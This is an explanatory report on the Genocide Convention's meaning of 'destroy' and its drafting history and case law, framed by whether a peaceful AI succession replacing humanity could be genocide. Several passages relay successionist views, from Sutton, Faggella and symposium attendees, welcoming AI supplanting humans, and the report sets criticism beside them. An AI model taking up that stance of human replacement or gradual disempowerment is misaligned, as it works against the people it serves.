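# Physical destruction and non-violent displacement of a group in genocide law, and the case of a peaceful AI succession

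## What does the Genocide Convention forbid, and what would a peaceful AI succession be?

Under international law, genocide is the crime of committing certain acts against a national, ethnic, racial or religious group with the aim of destroying that group. According to Schabas's *Convention for the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*, the lawyer Raphael Lemkin first used the word in a book published in late 1944. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty that defines the crime, known as the Genocide Convention, on 9 December 1948. It came into force on 12 January 1951, after twenty states had ratified it.

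The best-known genocide cases concern killings by armies and militias, but a group could also disappear without being attacked. Suppose that over two centuries machines take over all the work a people depends on for its living, its members have fewer children in each generation, and many of those who remain choose to move their minds into computers. At the end, nobody belongs to the group in the ordinary sense, and nobody has used force against its members. Some AI researchers expect roughly this future for all of humanity, and a few look forward to it. Whether it could be genocide depends on the wording of the Genocide Convention and how courts have interpreted it.

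### The text of Article II

The definition stands in Article II of the United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (1948). It has two halves, an act and a purpose. The act must be one of five on a closed list. The purpose is an "intent to destroy, in whole or in part," one of four kinds of group, which the treaty gives as "a national, ethnical, racial or religious group, as such". The listed acts are these:

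- Article II(a) covers "killing members of the group".
- Article II(b) covers "causing serious bodily or mental harm" to them.
- Article II(c), the conditions-of-life clause, covers "deliberately inflicting on the group conditions of life" that are "calculated to bring about its physical destruction", whether whole or partial.
- Article II(d), the births clause, covers "imposing measures intended to prevent births within the group".
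- Article II(e), the child-transfer clause, covers "forcibly transferring children of the group to another group".

Genocide does not require bloodshed, since two of the five acts, in the births clause and the child-transfer clause, can end a group without a single death. It does not require war either, since Article I also applies in peacetime. A peaceful disappearance is hard to fit into the definition mainly because killing, causing, inflicting, imposing and transferring are all things that somebody does to somebody else. The conditions-of-life clause adds "deliberately" and the child-transfer clause adds "forcibly". A population that shrinks through its own choices does not clearly fit any of the five acts, and neither does one that loses its language or its homeland while its members live on.

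Article IV applies to rulers, public officials and private individuals, so it would cover a company founder as well as a general. Article III also makes conspiracy, attempt, complicity, and direct and public incitement punishable.

### The intent to destroy

Lawyers call the purpose in Article II special intent, or *dolus specialis*. A person has special intent if they commit a listed act in order to destroy a protected group or a substantial part of it. Genocide requires this in addition to the ordinary intent to commit the act. Someone who deliberately kills a man commits murder, but commits genocide only if the killing is also meant to help destroy the man's group. The appeals chamber in the case of Zdravko Tolimir, a Bosnian Serb general, required proof of both intents, as quoted in Case Matrix Network's online digest of genocide judgments. Special intent is required for each of the five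 acts, and the person must have it when acting.

The judgments are less consistent on how far knowledge can substitute for purpose. In 1998 the trial chamber in the case of Jean-Paul Akayesu, a Rwandan mayor, wrote that the perpetrator must clearly seek the result. It also wrote that the perpetrator is culpable because he "knew or should have known" that his act would destroy the group, a standard that on its own would cover people who were only careless. Judges in the Yugoslav cases required purpose. The appeals chamber in Goran Jelisić's case required someone who "seeks to achieve the destruction" of the group, and the trial chamber that convicted Radislav Krstić limited genocide to acts done with that goal.

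An AI company that foresees that its products will leave a people without a living, and sells them anyway for profit, lacks the intent under the purpose standard, because it knows about the destruction but does not seek it. The digest supports this reading by listing, among evidence in favour of an accused, that the perpetrators targeted their victims only to steal their property. A kind motive, however, is no defence. The digest lists benign intention as evidence that does not rule out the intent, so a person who set out to end a people in the belief that its digital heirs would be happier would still be seeking its end.

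Perpetrators seldom announce their intent, so courts usually infer it from the scale of the atrocities, the systematic choice of victims from one group, the repetition of destructive acts, and any plan or policy. Genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference from the evidence. This test is hard to meet even after mass killing. Courthouse News, covering the hearings in the case against Myanmar, called intent one of the central hurdles for the state that brought it. In a market where every participant can point to a commercial reason for each decision, the evidence would almost always allow another reasonable inference.

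The words "in whole or in part" have a fairly settled meaning. The part must be substantial. In 2015 the appeals chamber in the case of Vujadin Popović treated the part's size as the starting point, measured both in absolute numbers and relative to the whole group. A smaller part may qualify if it is emblematic of the group or essential to its survival. The group does not have to perish, so an offender who kills some of its members with the required intent and is then stopped has committed genocide, even if the group recovers completely.

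### Which courts apply the Convention

States and individuals answer to different courts. Under Article IX, one member state can take another to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that settles disputes between states. The ICJ cannot prosecute anyone, and no person or company can bring a case there. The Gambia sued Myanmar under Article IX in November 2019 over its treatment of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. On 19 November 2026 the ICJ held that Myanmar had committed genocide against them during military operations in 2017. It also held that Myanmar had failed to prevent and punish genocide by individuals acting alongside its forces, as the UN's investigative mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM) sets out in *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar*.

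The judges divided nine to six. It was the first time the ICJ had found that a state committed genocide, according to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026). In 2007 the court held only that Serbia had failed to prevent the massacre of some 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica. The court's judgments are final and binding, but if a state ignores one, the court can only report the state to the UN Security Council.

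Under Article VI, individuals face criminal trial in the courts of the country where the act took place, or before an international tribunal whose jurisdiction the states concerned have accepted. The UN created two such tribunals in the 1990s, one for the former Yugoslavia (the ICTY) and one for Rwanda (the ICTR), and most of the detailed law on intent comes from them. The International Criminal Court (ICC), a permanent court for individuals that is separate from the ICJ, applies the same definition under Article 6 of its own statute, and its prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The same events can come before both the ICJ and a criminal court. The ICC's prosecutor opened an investigation into crimes against the Rohingya in 2019, according to Human Rights Watch's *Myanmar critical hearings in Rohingya genocide case* (2026), although Myanmar is not an ICC member.

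The courts also borrow from one another. *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal "Intent to Destroy"* (Deen-Racsmány, 2026) notes that at the ICJ hearings of January 2026 both states accepted the dominant reading of "intent to destroy", which the ICTY and ICTR had developed and the ICJ had confirmed. A ruling about one Bosnian general can therefore shape what a whole state, or in principle a technology company's director, may lawfully do. An AI system that acted on its own would be harder to fit into this law, since only states can be parties before the ICJ and Article IV lists only human offenders.

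### Outcome and means

It helps to ask two separate questions about any case. The outcome question is whether the result would be destruction in the legal sense. Courts have read that as physical or biological destruction, meaning that the group's members die or the group stops reproducing. The means question is whether anybody committed one of the five acts the Convention lists.

Suppose a religious minority of 5,000 people lives in one valley. Soldiers shoot forty of them to frighten the others into leaving, and the others rebuild their community across the border. Killing is an act listed in the Convention, so the case meets the test for means. It fails the test for outcome, and so isn't genocide, because the soldiers wanted to empty the valley and the group lives on elsewhere. Now suppose instead that the members come to believe the world is about to end and freely decide to have no more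 children. Ninety years later, the last of them dies of natural causes. The group no longer exists, but this isn't genocide either, because no one imposed anything on them and the case therefore fails the test for means.

Unlike the expulsion in the valley, real expulsions usually involve killing, which may be evidence that the killers wanted more than to make the group leave. The ICJ found genocide in Myanmar even though large numbers of Rohingya escaped, and about 1.2 million now live in Bangladesh.

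Even if the answer to both questions is yes, there is no genocide unless a person or state intended to destroy the group. The law does not require that the group actually perish, so a court considers the outcome mostly by asking what the accused was trying to achieve. In a typical trial the group has survived and the accused's aim is in dispute, whereas after a peaceful AI succession the group might be gone and it would be hard to find anyone who had aimed at that.

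### AI succession and its three routes

AI succession is the replacement of human beings by AI systems as the main inhabitants or rulers of the future. It is peaceful when nobody is attacked. This excludes the scenarios in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), such as one in which some people come to favour killing off humanity to give AI a "fresh start". Peaceful succession could take three routes, which could easily overlap in practice.

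Outcompetition means that AI systems gain, through ordinary competition, the income, land and energy that people need to live. *Eigenism* (2026), a paper on ethics for a future that humans and AIs share, says such a replacement "need not come as open violence". It may come as economic forces wear away people's influence while they stand by. Researchers call this slow loss of influence gradual disempowerment. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* observed that some versions of it violate nobody's property rights.

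Declining births would make each generation smaller than the last until none followed, though everyone alive could still reach old age. AI might add to the decline if, for example, artificial companions replaced partners, or if people expected their children to have no role in the future.

Absorption means that people become digital successors, merge with them, or give way to them. The usual example is mind uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to a computer. Among supporters of absorption, Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) distinguishes transhumanists, who hope to preserve some version of humanity on better hardware, from posthumanists, who want descendants that leave humanity behind altogether.

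### Who expects succession, and who objects

The most prominent researcher to predict succession is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta. He helped found reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, and received the Turing Award, the highest in his field, in 2025. Later that year, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, he called succession to "digital intelligence or augmented humans" inevitable. He argued that no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, so there is no consensus on how to run the world; that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; that they will not stop at the human level; and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

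Patel accepted all four steps of Sutton's argument, but they establish less than the word "succession" suggests. The last step concerns resources and power, and a humanity that had lost both might go on living and having children for a very long time, as powerless peoples have done before. Genocide law does not protect a group's power. The Convention would become relevant only if the loss of power led to deaths or an end to births, and Sutton's argument does not show that it would.

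Sutton also welcomes the change. He told Patel that the arrival of designed minds is the fourth great stage of the universe, after dust, stars and life-bearing planets, and that people should take pride in it. He thinks people can choose whether to regard the AIs as offspring or as strangers. Patel replied that kinship would not be enough to reassure people, since they would worry about handing over power even to the next human generation if they knew it would be Nazis. Sutton later added the condition that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". He was not talking about law, but his condition is similar to the distinction that Article II draws with the words "imposing" and "forcibly".

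On other occasions Sutton has sounded less concerned with what happens to people. *What is the future of AI alignment?*, from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, reports him arguing that humans should not resist the rise of AI and that treating powerful systems as slaves would be unethical. David A. Price interviewed him for a 2025 Wall Street Journal essay about people Price calls "cheerful apocalyptics". Landymore took up the label in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. Price asked whether Sutton would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity, which would not be a peaceful succession. In the extract in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton begins his answer by saying that he sees nothing "sacred about human DNA".

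Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, is more of a campaigner. He hosts a podcast series named after his phrase "worthy successor", which means an AI so far beyond human beings that they would want it to take their place. In *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, an episode with Sutton, Faggella describes the show's subject as what comes after man. Another guest, the cosmologist Martin Rees, regards humanity as a stepping stone. The title of his episode, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, makes the handover conditional on the AIs being conscious.

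In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences. Samuel attended, as did people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Faggella told them that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe and that humanity is a torch that carries the flame for now. He suggested that if AI can carry it further, it would be silly to "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes". Over drinks afterwards, a biologist said he looked forward to a merger of humans and AI that only a select group would get through. A researcher from a large AI company said he did not mind if no humans survived, since AI had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

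Those two remarks describe different futures, and Faggella doesn't necessarily want either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites him when it notes that some successionists explicitly oppose human torment and destruction but are open to the replacement of humanity as we know it. In January 2026 he discussed the varieties of succession, including ones to avoid, with the writer Robert Wright in Wright's *AI After Us* (2026). The biologist's remark may trouble a lawyer most, because it leaves open what happens to everyone outside the select group.

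Brad Carson, a former member of the US Congress, objected at the symposium, saying that he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Samuel replies that value is always value to someone. She argues that there is no cosmic vantage point from which AI could be worth more than people, and that people are valuable to themselves. She does not think humanity should stay as it is, though, and she finds Pope Leo's call in *Magnifica Humanitas* to "remain profoundly human" insufficient as a guide because human beings have always changed themselves.

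*Eigenism* traces the temptation to replace humans with AI to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. If digital minds cost less to run and are easier to keep content, a utilitarian seems bound to prefer a great many of them to a few humans. The paper instead gives most weight to individuals who bring something irreplaceable to a community, so adding many interchangeable minds counts for little. This rules out replacing humans with copies, but it looks weaker against a successor that really is irreplaceable, which is the kind Faggella hopes for.

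In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues that such ideas catch on because the dangers of AI are painful to think about, and a story in which replacement is desirable, heroic or inevitable relieves the pain. He expects cultural evolution to produce and spread such stories. This might well explain their popularity, but a comforting belief can still be true, so Sutton's four steps still need to be answered on their merits.

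None of these people is arguing about the Genocide Convention. To connect the two subjects, this report assumes that the people AI would replace belong to national, ethnic, racial or religious groups that the Convention protects. Courts developed the law in cases about massacres, detention camps and expulsions, so applying it to groups that are outcompeted, have fewer children or are absorbed means reasoning from those decisions.

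## Why was cultural genocide left out of the Convention?

Raphael Lemkin coined the word genocide to mean something broader than the crime Article II defines. Diplomats narrowed his idea between 1947 and 1948, and lawyers later treated that narrowing as the main evidence of what "destroy" means.

### Lemkin's original concept

Lemkin (1944), in *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe*, defined genocide as the destruction of a nation or an ethnic group, and added that this need not happen at once or through mass killing. He had in mind "a coordinated plan of different actions" to annihilate a group by attacking the foundations of its life, including its political institutions, language, religion and economy as well as the health and lives of its members. In his example, an occupier that confiscates the property of people who have left the country may only be violating their individual rights, but one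 that takes property from people solely because they are Poles, Jews or Czechs weakens the nation they belong to.

Most of the chapter describes how Germany was doing this in occupied Europe. In Luxembourg, the authorities made German the only language of instruction in schools and required people with foreign first names to take German ones. When the Germans took over Poland's Post Office Savings Bank, which held the deposits of millions of Poles, they repaid only customers who could prove German origin. In the parts of Poland that Germany annexed, Poles could not marry each other without the governor's permission, which he refused on principle. Germans received 93 per cent of their pre-war calories, Poles in the unannexed part of occupied Poland 66 per cent, and Jews 20 per cent. Lemkin counted these measures and the mass killings as techniques of one crime.

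Lemkin also divided genocide into two phases. The oppressor first destroys the "national pattern" of the oppressed group and then imposes its own, either on the people who remain or on the land alone, after removing the group and bringing in settlers. His concept of genocide therefore included expulsion followed by colonisation.

It is less clear that Lemkin thought an attack on culture alone was genocide. Luck argues in *Cultural Genocide* that Lemkin would have found it hard to think of such an attack as a separate crime, because he regarded physical, biological and cultural destruction as parts of a single undertaking. The 1944 chapter supports Luck. In it, Lemkin rejected the term "Germanization" as too narrow because it implied that the Poles survived as human beings and only their national pattern changed. Yet he later regretted that the Convention had dropped its cultural provisions.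 In *The Holocaust, Genocide and the Origins of the Commensurability Problem*, Moses attributes the concept's breadth to the politics of the time, when Lemkin wanted one word for what both Jews and other victims of Nazi occupation had suffered.

### The drafts of 1947 and 1948

The UN Secretariat produced the first draft of the treaty in June 1947, with Lemkin as one of its three expert advisers. It protected linguistic and political groups as well as racial, national and religious ones. The news agency report JTA's *Issues Draft of Genocide Resolution to Prevent Murder of Racial Religious Groups* and a speech by the Greek delegate at the United Nations' *Eighty-Second Meeting* (1948) together give the main contents of its three categories:

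- Physical genocide meant killing members of a group or putting them in conditions where death was inevitable, for example through concentration camps, starvation or medical experiments.
- Biological genocide meant keeping a group from reproducing by sterilising its members, breaking up families or obstructing marriages.
- Cultural genocide meant destroying a group's specific characteristics. It included banning the national language, destroying books and historical or religious monuments, and forcibly transferring children to another group.

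Even this draft did not count a policy of forced assimilation as genocide, according to an article in the legal journal *JUSTICE*. A later Secretariat note described genocide in the widest sense as destroying a group's characteristics "by brutal means", so ordinary pressure on a minority to adopt the majority's ways would probably have stayed lawful.

The Secretariat did not expect governments to accept everything in the draft. Schabas's *Nuremberg and the Drafting of the Genocide Convention* quotes Henri Donnedieu de Vabres, another of the three experts, who called the draft a "maximum programme" from which the General Assembly could choose. Later that year, France asked the Assembly to limit genocide to its physical and biological forms. It argued that a ban on cultural genocide would invite political interference in states' domestic affairs and was really a matter of protecting minorities.

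In spring 1948 an Ad Hoc Committee of seven states (China, France, Lebanon, Poland, the Soviet Union, the United States and Venezuela) rewrote the text. The Soviet delegate, Platon Morozov, wanted the treaty to cover cultural destruction and cited what the Germans had done in Luxembourg, Lorraine, Poland and occupied Soviet territory. According to the committee's United Nations minutes, the Venezuelan delegate agreed, recalling that the Assembly had referred in its 1946 resolution on genocide to the cultural contributions humanity loses when a group disappears.

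The members then argued about where to put cultural genocide. Morozov and the Chinese delegate wanted one article covering every form of genocide. The chairman feared that a single article would make the treaty harder to adopt, since, according to the United Nations minutes, "many governments were opposed" to including cultural genocide. The committee ended up with two articles. Article II covered physical and biological acts, and Article III covered deliberate attacks on a group's language, religion or culture. This arrangement probably made cultural genocide easier to drop, because delegates could delete Article III and keep the rest of the treaty.

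### The votes on cultural genocide

The draft then went to the Sixth Committee, the General Assembly's legal committee, on which all 58 member states sat. On 25 October 1948 the committee voted 25 to 16, with four abstentions, to leave out cultural genocide. Thirteen members did not take part, so fewer than half of all members voted for the exclusion.

New Zealand voted with the majority. France and the United States had opposed the idea from an early stage, while the strongest support for keeping the article came from Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union tried again in the full Assembly on 9 December, proposing a new article with much the same wording. The proposal lost by 31 votes to 14, with ten abstentions, according to JTA's *U.N. General Assembly Approves International Convention Outlawing Genocide* (1948).

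In that last debate Byelorussia, then a Soviet republic with its own UN seat, argued that the destruction of cultural centres had been an essential part of what the Nazis did. The Netherlands refused to support any amendment, replying that the Sixth Committee had already examined these questions at length, according to the record of the United Nations' *Hundred and Seventy-Ninth Plenary Meeting* (1948). Pakistan strongly supported the Soviet proposal. India rejected it, arguing that cultural genocide was not commensurate with physical genocide, according to a New Zealand newspaper report, the Gisborne Herald's *Unanimous Vote of UNO Assembly to Ban Genocide* (1948). The Assembly then adopted the Convention by 55 votes to none.

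India's objection was about proportion, while many delegates on the Sixth Committee argued that the treatment of minorities belonged in human rights law. Some governments also wanted to protect their own policies. According to the article in *JUSTICE*, colonial states such as the United States, France and Britain, and states with indigenous peoples such as Canada and Australia, warned that a ban on cultural genocide might impede conduct they considered legitimate. The Maple's *Behind Canada's Decades-Long Scheme to Avoid Genocide Punishment* argues that Canada worked for a definition narrow enough to protect it from accusations over its forced assimilation of Indigenous people. This is a critic's account of Canada's motives, but governments openly expressed fear for assimilation policies in another UN committee that autumn.

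That committee was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the obvious place for the matter if it belonged in human rights law. The Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Denmark proposed an article on minorities. *Minorities the missing article in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1999) reports that immigration countries in the Americas, along with Australia and New Zealand, opposed it because they feared it might hinder assimilation. The Assembly adopted the Declaration without the article and referred the question to a sub-commission for further study.

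International criminal law did not cover cultural genocide either. As Schabas explains, the Nuremberg judges had punished persecution as a crime against humanity only when it was connected with the war. A government that suppressed a minority's language in peacetime therefore committed no international crime. In 1948 no other treaty or court was ready to deal with cultural genocide, though those who argued that it belonged elsewhere may have been sincere.

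### How the transfer of children survived

The forcible transfer of children was the only act on the Secretariat's list of cultural genocide that reached the final treaty. The Ad Hoc Committee had left it out of Article II, and Greece proposed adding it. The Sixth Committee dealt with it on 23 October, two days before it voted on cultural genocide.

The Greek delegate, Vallindas, argued that taking children away had physical and biological effects as well as cultural ones. He said it could expose them to conditions likely to cause serious harm or death, and could destroy a group as effectively as preventing births. The American delegate, Maktos, asked what difference it made to a group whether somebody prevented a child's birth half an hour before it or abducted the child half an hour after. Uruguay's delegate came closer to a cultural argument. He wanted to condemn people who abducted infants,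 forced them to change religion and educated them to become enemies of their own people.

Morozov opposed the amendment. He said that nobody had been able to cite a case in which transferring children had destroyed a group, and that the Germans had taken children for slave labour. The Dutch delegate asked whether sending children to schools of another language or religion would count. The Polish delegate pointed out that UN agencies had themselves evacuated children from war zones. He also thought Greece was making a political point, because Vallindas had mentioned the abduction of Greek children.

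Belgium moved to postpone the question until the committee had decided on cultural genocide, and lost by 20 votes to 17, with five abstentions. The committee then adopted the Greek amendment on child transfer by 20 votes to 13, with 13 abstentions, before it had decided whether the treaty would cover cultural genocide. In a historical note, the United Nations reverses this order, saying that the committee voted to exclude cultural genocide and "subsequently" agreed to this exception.

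States also split differently on the two votes. The United States opposed a ban on cultural genocide but supported the clause on children, while the Soviet Union did the opposite. Yugoslavia voted against the clause partly to be consistent, since the committee had just rejected a broader Syrian amendment on forcing people from their homes, but its delegate was willing to call forced transfer for assimilation cultural genocide. Siam, now Thailand, abstained because its delegate wanted the clause to apply only if the children were completely absorbed into the new group and lost their former identity.

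### The 1996 commentary

In 1996, the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that helps the General Assembly develop international law, finished a draft code of international crimes that repeated the Convention's definition of genocide. In its commentary, the commission wrote that the Convention's preparatory work clearly shows that "destruction" means the material destruction of a group by physical or biological means, not the loss of its national, linguistic, religious or cultural identity. As evidence, it cited the provisions on cultural genocide that appeared in the drafts of 1947 and 1948 but not in the final text. It classified the transfer of children, along with the prevention of births, as biological genocide. Courts have since relied on the commission's reading.

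The vote of 25 October proves that the Convention contains no separate offence of destroying a language, religion or culture. It is weaker evidence of what it means to "destroy" a group under Article II, because the article the committee deleted was about destroying a culture.

A government can try to end part of a group's culture without trying to destroy the group. For example, it might ban a minority's language but be content for the minority to go on living as a recognised community with its own villages and religion. The deleted article would have covered this. Now suppose a government takes every child from a people of 3,000 and places them with families across the country, so that in seventy years nobody will belong to that people. It kills no one, and the children grow up and have children of their own. Forcibly transferring children is one of the acts listed in Article II, and in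 ordinary language this government has set out to destroy the group. We cannot tell from the vote on cultural genocide whether it has the intent that Article II requires.

The commission could reply that the government is destroying the group biologically, since the group loses its next generation just as it would through sterilisation. Maktos made this argument, and it fairly explains why many delegates supported the clause. But it stretches the word "biological", because the children survive and reproduce. They lose their membership of the group, which depends largely on language, religion and upbringing, and the commission had said that losing those things was not enough.

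Another objection to the commission's reading relies on the word "physical". On 23 October the committee voted 23 to 7, with seven abstentions, for a version of the conditions-of-life clause that referred to "physical destruction", while the opening words of Article II say only "destroy". If "destroy" already meant physical destruction, "physical" would seem redundant. I doubt this argument works, because on the commission's reading "destroy" also covers biological destruction, so "physical" still narrows the clause. The delegates also did not choose every word with great care. The Belgian delegate remarked at the same meeting that a committee of 58 members could not produce a draft that was perfect in style.

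The speeches of 23 October support the commission's view of Article II better than the vote it relied on. Morozov opposed the clause on children because "it was physical destruction that was under consideration". Vallindas, who wanted the clause, insisted that his amendment concerned physical genocide. Maktos said that even if the treaty came to include cultural genocide, a judge in a child-transfer case would still have to decide whether physical genocide was involved. The leading speakers on both sides thus shared the commission's view, or something close to it. But only a few of the twenty states that voted for the clause gave reasons, and Uruguay's reasons included the children's forced change of religion.

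The drafting history is also limited as evidence of what the Convention means. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a court starts from the ordinary meaning of the words in their context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. It uses the drafting history to confirm that meaning, or to settle it if the words are ambiguous or lead to an absurd result. "Destroy a group" is ambiguous enough for the history to count, and on balance the history supports the commission's reading, though less clearly than the commission claimed. The case for that reading is weakest where somebody deliberately uses a listed act to dissolve a group whose members all survive.

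## What do courts mean by destroying a group?

International courts hold that genocide requires an aim to destroy a group physically or biologically. The ICTY established this rule in the case of Radislav Krstić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops took part in the massacre at Srebrenica in July 1995. The same case tested the rule, because the forces that shot the men put the women and children on buses and let them live.

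### The massacre at Srebrenica

Srebrenica is a town in eastern Bosnia. The Bosnian Serb leaders wanted a state, and without the town and the land around it, that state would have been split in two. The UN Security Council declared Srebrenica a safe area in April 1993. By 1995 about 40,000 Bosnian Muslims lived there, many of them refugees from nearby villages, according to the appeal judgment in the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Radislav Krstić* (2004). They made up about 2.9 per cent of all Bosnian Muslims.

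The *Partial Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen*, by one of the five appeal judges, traced the killings to March 1995, when Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb president, issued a directive ordering the army to leave the inhabitants "no hope of further survival or life". He also told it to block aid convoys, and by early July civilians were dying of starvation. The army took the town on 11 July. Its commander, Ratko Mladić, said at a hotel meeting the next day that the Muslims of Srebrenica "can either survive or disappear".

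Soldiers separated out the men and drove the women, children and elderly people to territory under Muslim control. Over the following days they executed between seven and eight thousand men and boys. They killed more than a thousand prisoners in one farm warehouse on 13 July. Two days later a colonel told Krstić by telephone that he still had "3,500 parcels" to distribute and asked him for 15 to 30 men. The trial judges understood the parcels to be prisoners awaiting execution.

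### The trial judgment of 2001

The trial chamber convicted Krstić of genocide in August 2001. Around paragraph 580 of the judgment, the judges considered what "destroy" means. They knew that some recent authorities had read the word broadly, but they felt bound by the principle of legality, under which nobody may be punished for something that was not a crime when they did it. They therefore concluded that the law covered only acts aimed at physical or biological destruction. A campaign "attacking only the cultural or sociological characteristics of a human group" would not be genocide (quoted in the ICTY's summary of the appeal, *The Prosecutor v. Radislav Krstic*, 2004).

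The judges still accepted cultural attacks as evidence of intent. People who set out to kill a group often wreck its places of worship too, so the judges treated the destruction of mosques and houses in Srebrenica as a sign that the killers wanted to destroy the group physically.

The chamber still had to explain how the army could have intended physical destruction when it let most of the community go. It reasoned that the killers must have known what the deaths would do to everyone else. Srebrenica was a traditional patriarchal society, and the army was killing two or three generations of its men while expelling the rest of the population. Without the men, the community could not retake the town. The chamber concluded that the killings and expulsions together would inevitably lead to "the physical disappearance of the Bosnian Muslim population at Srebrenica".

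The words "at Srebrenica" matter because a population can disappear from a town when its members have died or left, and most of the people of Srebrenica had left. The chamber therefore needed more to show that the killers meant to destroy the community and not simply to remove it.

### The appeal judgment of 2004

Krstić's lawyers used this gap to argue that the trial chamber had stretched "destroy" to include driving a community from its home. The appeals chamber rejected the argument in April 2004, but it agreed, in paragraph 25 of its judgment, that the Convention and customary law prohibit only the physical or biological destruction of a human group.

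The judges reasoned in four steps from the killing of the men to an intent to destroy the whole community. First, the soldiers intentionally killed members of the group, which is a listed act. Second, the killings and the removal of everyone else were evidence that some members of the army's main staff intended to destroy all the Muslims of Srebrenica. Third, those Muslims were the relevant part of a larger protected group, the Bosnian Muslims. Fourth, the part was substantial, though only 2.9 per cent of the whole, because the town was strategically vital and well known, and its fate would show other Bosnian Muslims how defenceless they were.

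The second step needed the most support. In paragraph 28, the appeals chamber supported it partly by considering how the killings affected the community's ability to have children. The dead men made up about a fifth of the community. Because the authorities listed most of them as missing, their wives could not remarry and have more children. The judges therefore found that the killings had "severe procreative implications" and might lead to the community's extinction. They also thought that moving the women and children away removed any remaining chance of the community re-forming in Srebrenica. They suggested that the army had spared the women and children because their deaths would have been harder to hide from the world.

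The evidence about remarriage is not very strong, because a missing man can later be declared dead, which frees his widow to marry, and boys who survive grow up. The judges wrote only that the community was "potentially" facing extinction. They had much firmer evidence that the community could not live in Srebrenica again, but their own rule does not count the loss of a place and a social order as destruction. They stated a narrow test and then relied heavily on social facts to find that it was met.

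The trial chamber also had trouble with the words "in part". In one passage it described the men of military age as a substantial part of the Bosnian Muslims. On that view, it would not have needed to explain why the women and children survived, because the killers plainly did intend to destroy the men physically. The appeals chamber called the passage imprecise and held that the relevant part was the whole Srebrenica community. The choice matters because the smaller the part a court selects, the easier it is to show that somebody meant to destroy all of it physically.

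The appeals chamber confirmed that genocide had taken place at Srebrenica but reduced Krstić's conviction to aiding and abetting genocide and his sentence to 35 years. It found that he knew about the plan and allowed the army to use his troops and equipment, but did not share the aim of destroying the group.

### Judge Shahabuddeen's dissent

Shahabuddeen agreed that Srebrenica was a genocide and thought Krstić had shared the aim. He did not accept that the narrow test was right, but he thought that if it applied, the damage to the community's families met it.

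He argued that each listed act must take a physical or biological form, such as killing someone or preventing births, but that the person who commits it need not want the group to end in the same way. A killer might instead want the survivors to scatter, lose touch and stop being a people.

Suppose a militia kills 200 people, chosen at random, from a religious minority of 50,000. It wants to terrify the rest into giving up their religion and assimilating into the majority, and is content to let them live. Under the rule in paragraph 25, this is mass murder and probably the crime against humanity of persecution, but it isn't genocide. In Shahabuddeen's view it could be genocide, because the militia used a listed act to try to end the group.

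Shahabuddeen's main reason was that the Convention protects groups, and a group consists of the characteristics, often intangible, that bind a collection of people together as a social unit. If someone kills in order to wipe out those characteristics and succeeds, the group is gone. He was unconvinced by the argument that this isn't genocide because the other members are still alive.

He accepted two exceptions. The conditions-of-life clause refers expressly to physical destruction, and he thought the births clause implied a physical or biological aim. In his view the other clauses contained no such limit.

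Shahabuddeen denied that he was bringing back cultural genocide. On his reading, a government that closed a minority's schools and burned its books, but committed none of the listed acts, would not be guilty of genocide, even if it wanted the minority to disappear. His position is therefore more modest than Lemkin's. He can also answer an objection based on the drafting history, because the article deleted in 1948 dealt with attacks on culture, and his theory always requires one of the acts that the drafters kept.

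### Courts that took a wider view

Some judges moved in the same direction. In January 2005 an ICTY trial chamber convicted Vidoje Blagojević, an officer who served under Krstić, of complicity in genocide at Srebrenica. The chamber said it was following the rule that destruction must be physical or biological, but it gave those words an unusual meaning. It held that forcible transfer could lead to a group's material destruction if the group could not re-form, particularly when the transfer separated its members from one another. The judges reasoned that a group consists of its individual members and also its history, traditions and relationships, including its relationship with its land.

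If breaking up a community counts as physical destruction even when everyone survives, the word "physical" loses most of its meaning and the two readings hardly differ. In 2007, the appeals chamber reversed Blagojević's conviction for complicity in genocide because the evidence did not show that he knew of the main perpetrators' genocidal intent.

The trial chamber in the case of Momčilo Krajišnik, the wartime speaker of the Bosnian Serb parliament, said more directly in paragraph 854 of its 2006 judgment that destruction was not limited to the physical or biological kind. A group could also be destroyed by removing its children or cutting the bonds between its members. In a footnote, the judges added that a group's members are physical but its bonds, culture and beliefs are not, so they saw little sense in reducing the group's destruction to something physical. They still acquitted Krajišnik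 of genocide because they found no proof that anyone had the necessary intent, but they convicted him of crimes against humanity.

The wide reading did lead to a conviction that was upheld in Germany. Nikola Jorgić, a Bosnian Serb who had lived in Germany for many years, led a paramilitary group in northern Bosnia in 1992. In 1997, a court in Düsseldorf convicted him of genocide and murder for crimes that included the shooting of 22 villagers, and sentenced him to life in prison. It held that a perpetrator need only intend to destroy the group as a social unit with its own character and sense of belonging. Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the genocide conviction in 1999. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted the wide reading in 2000, reasoning that the law protects a group's social existence.

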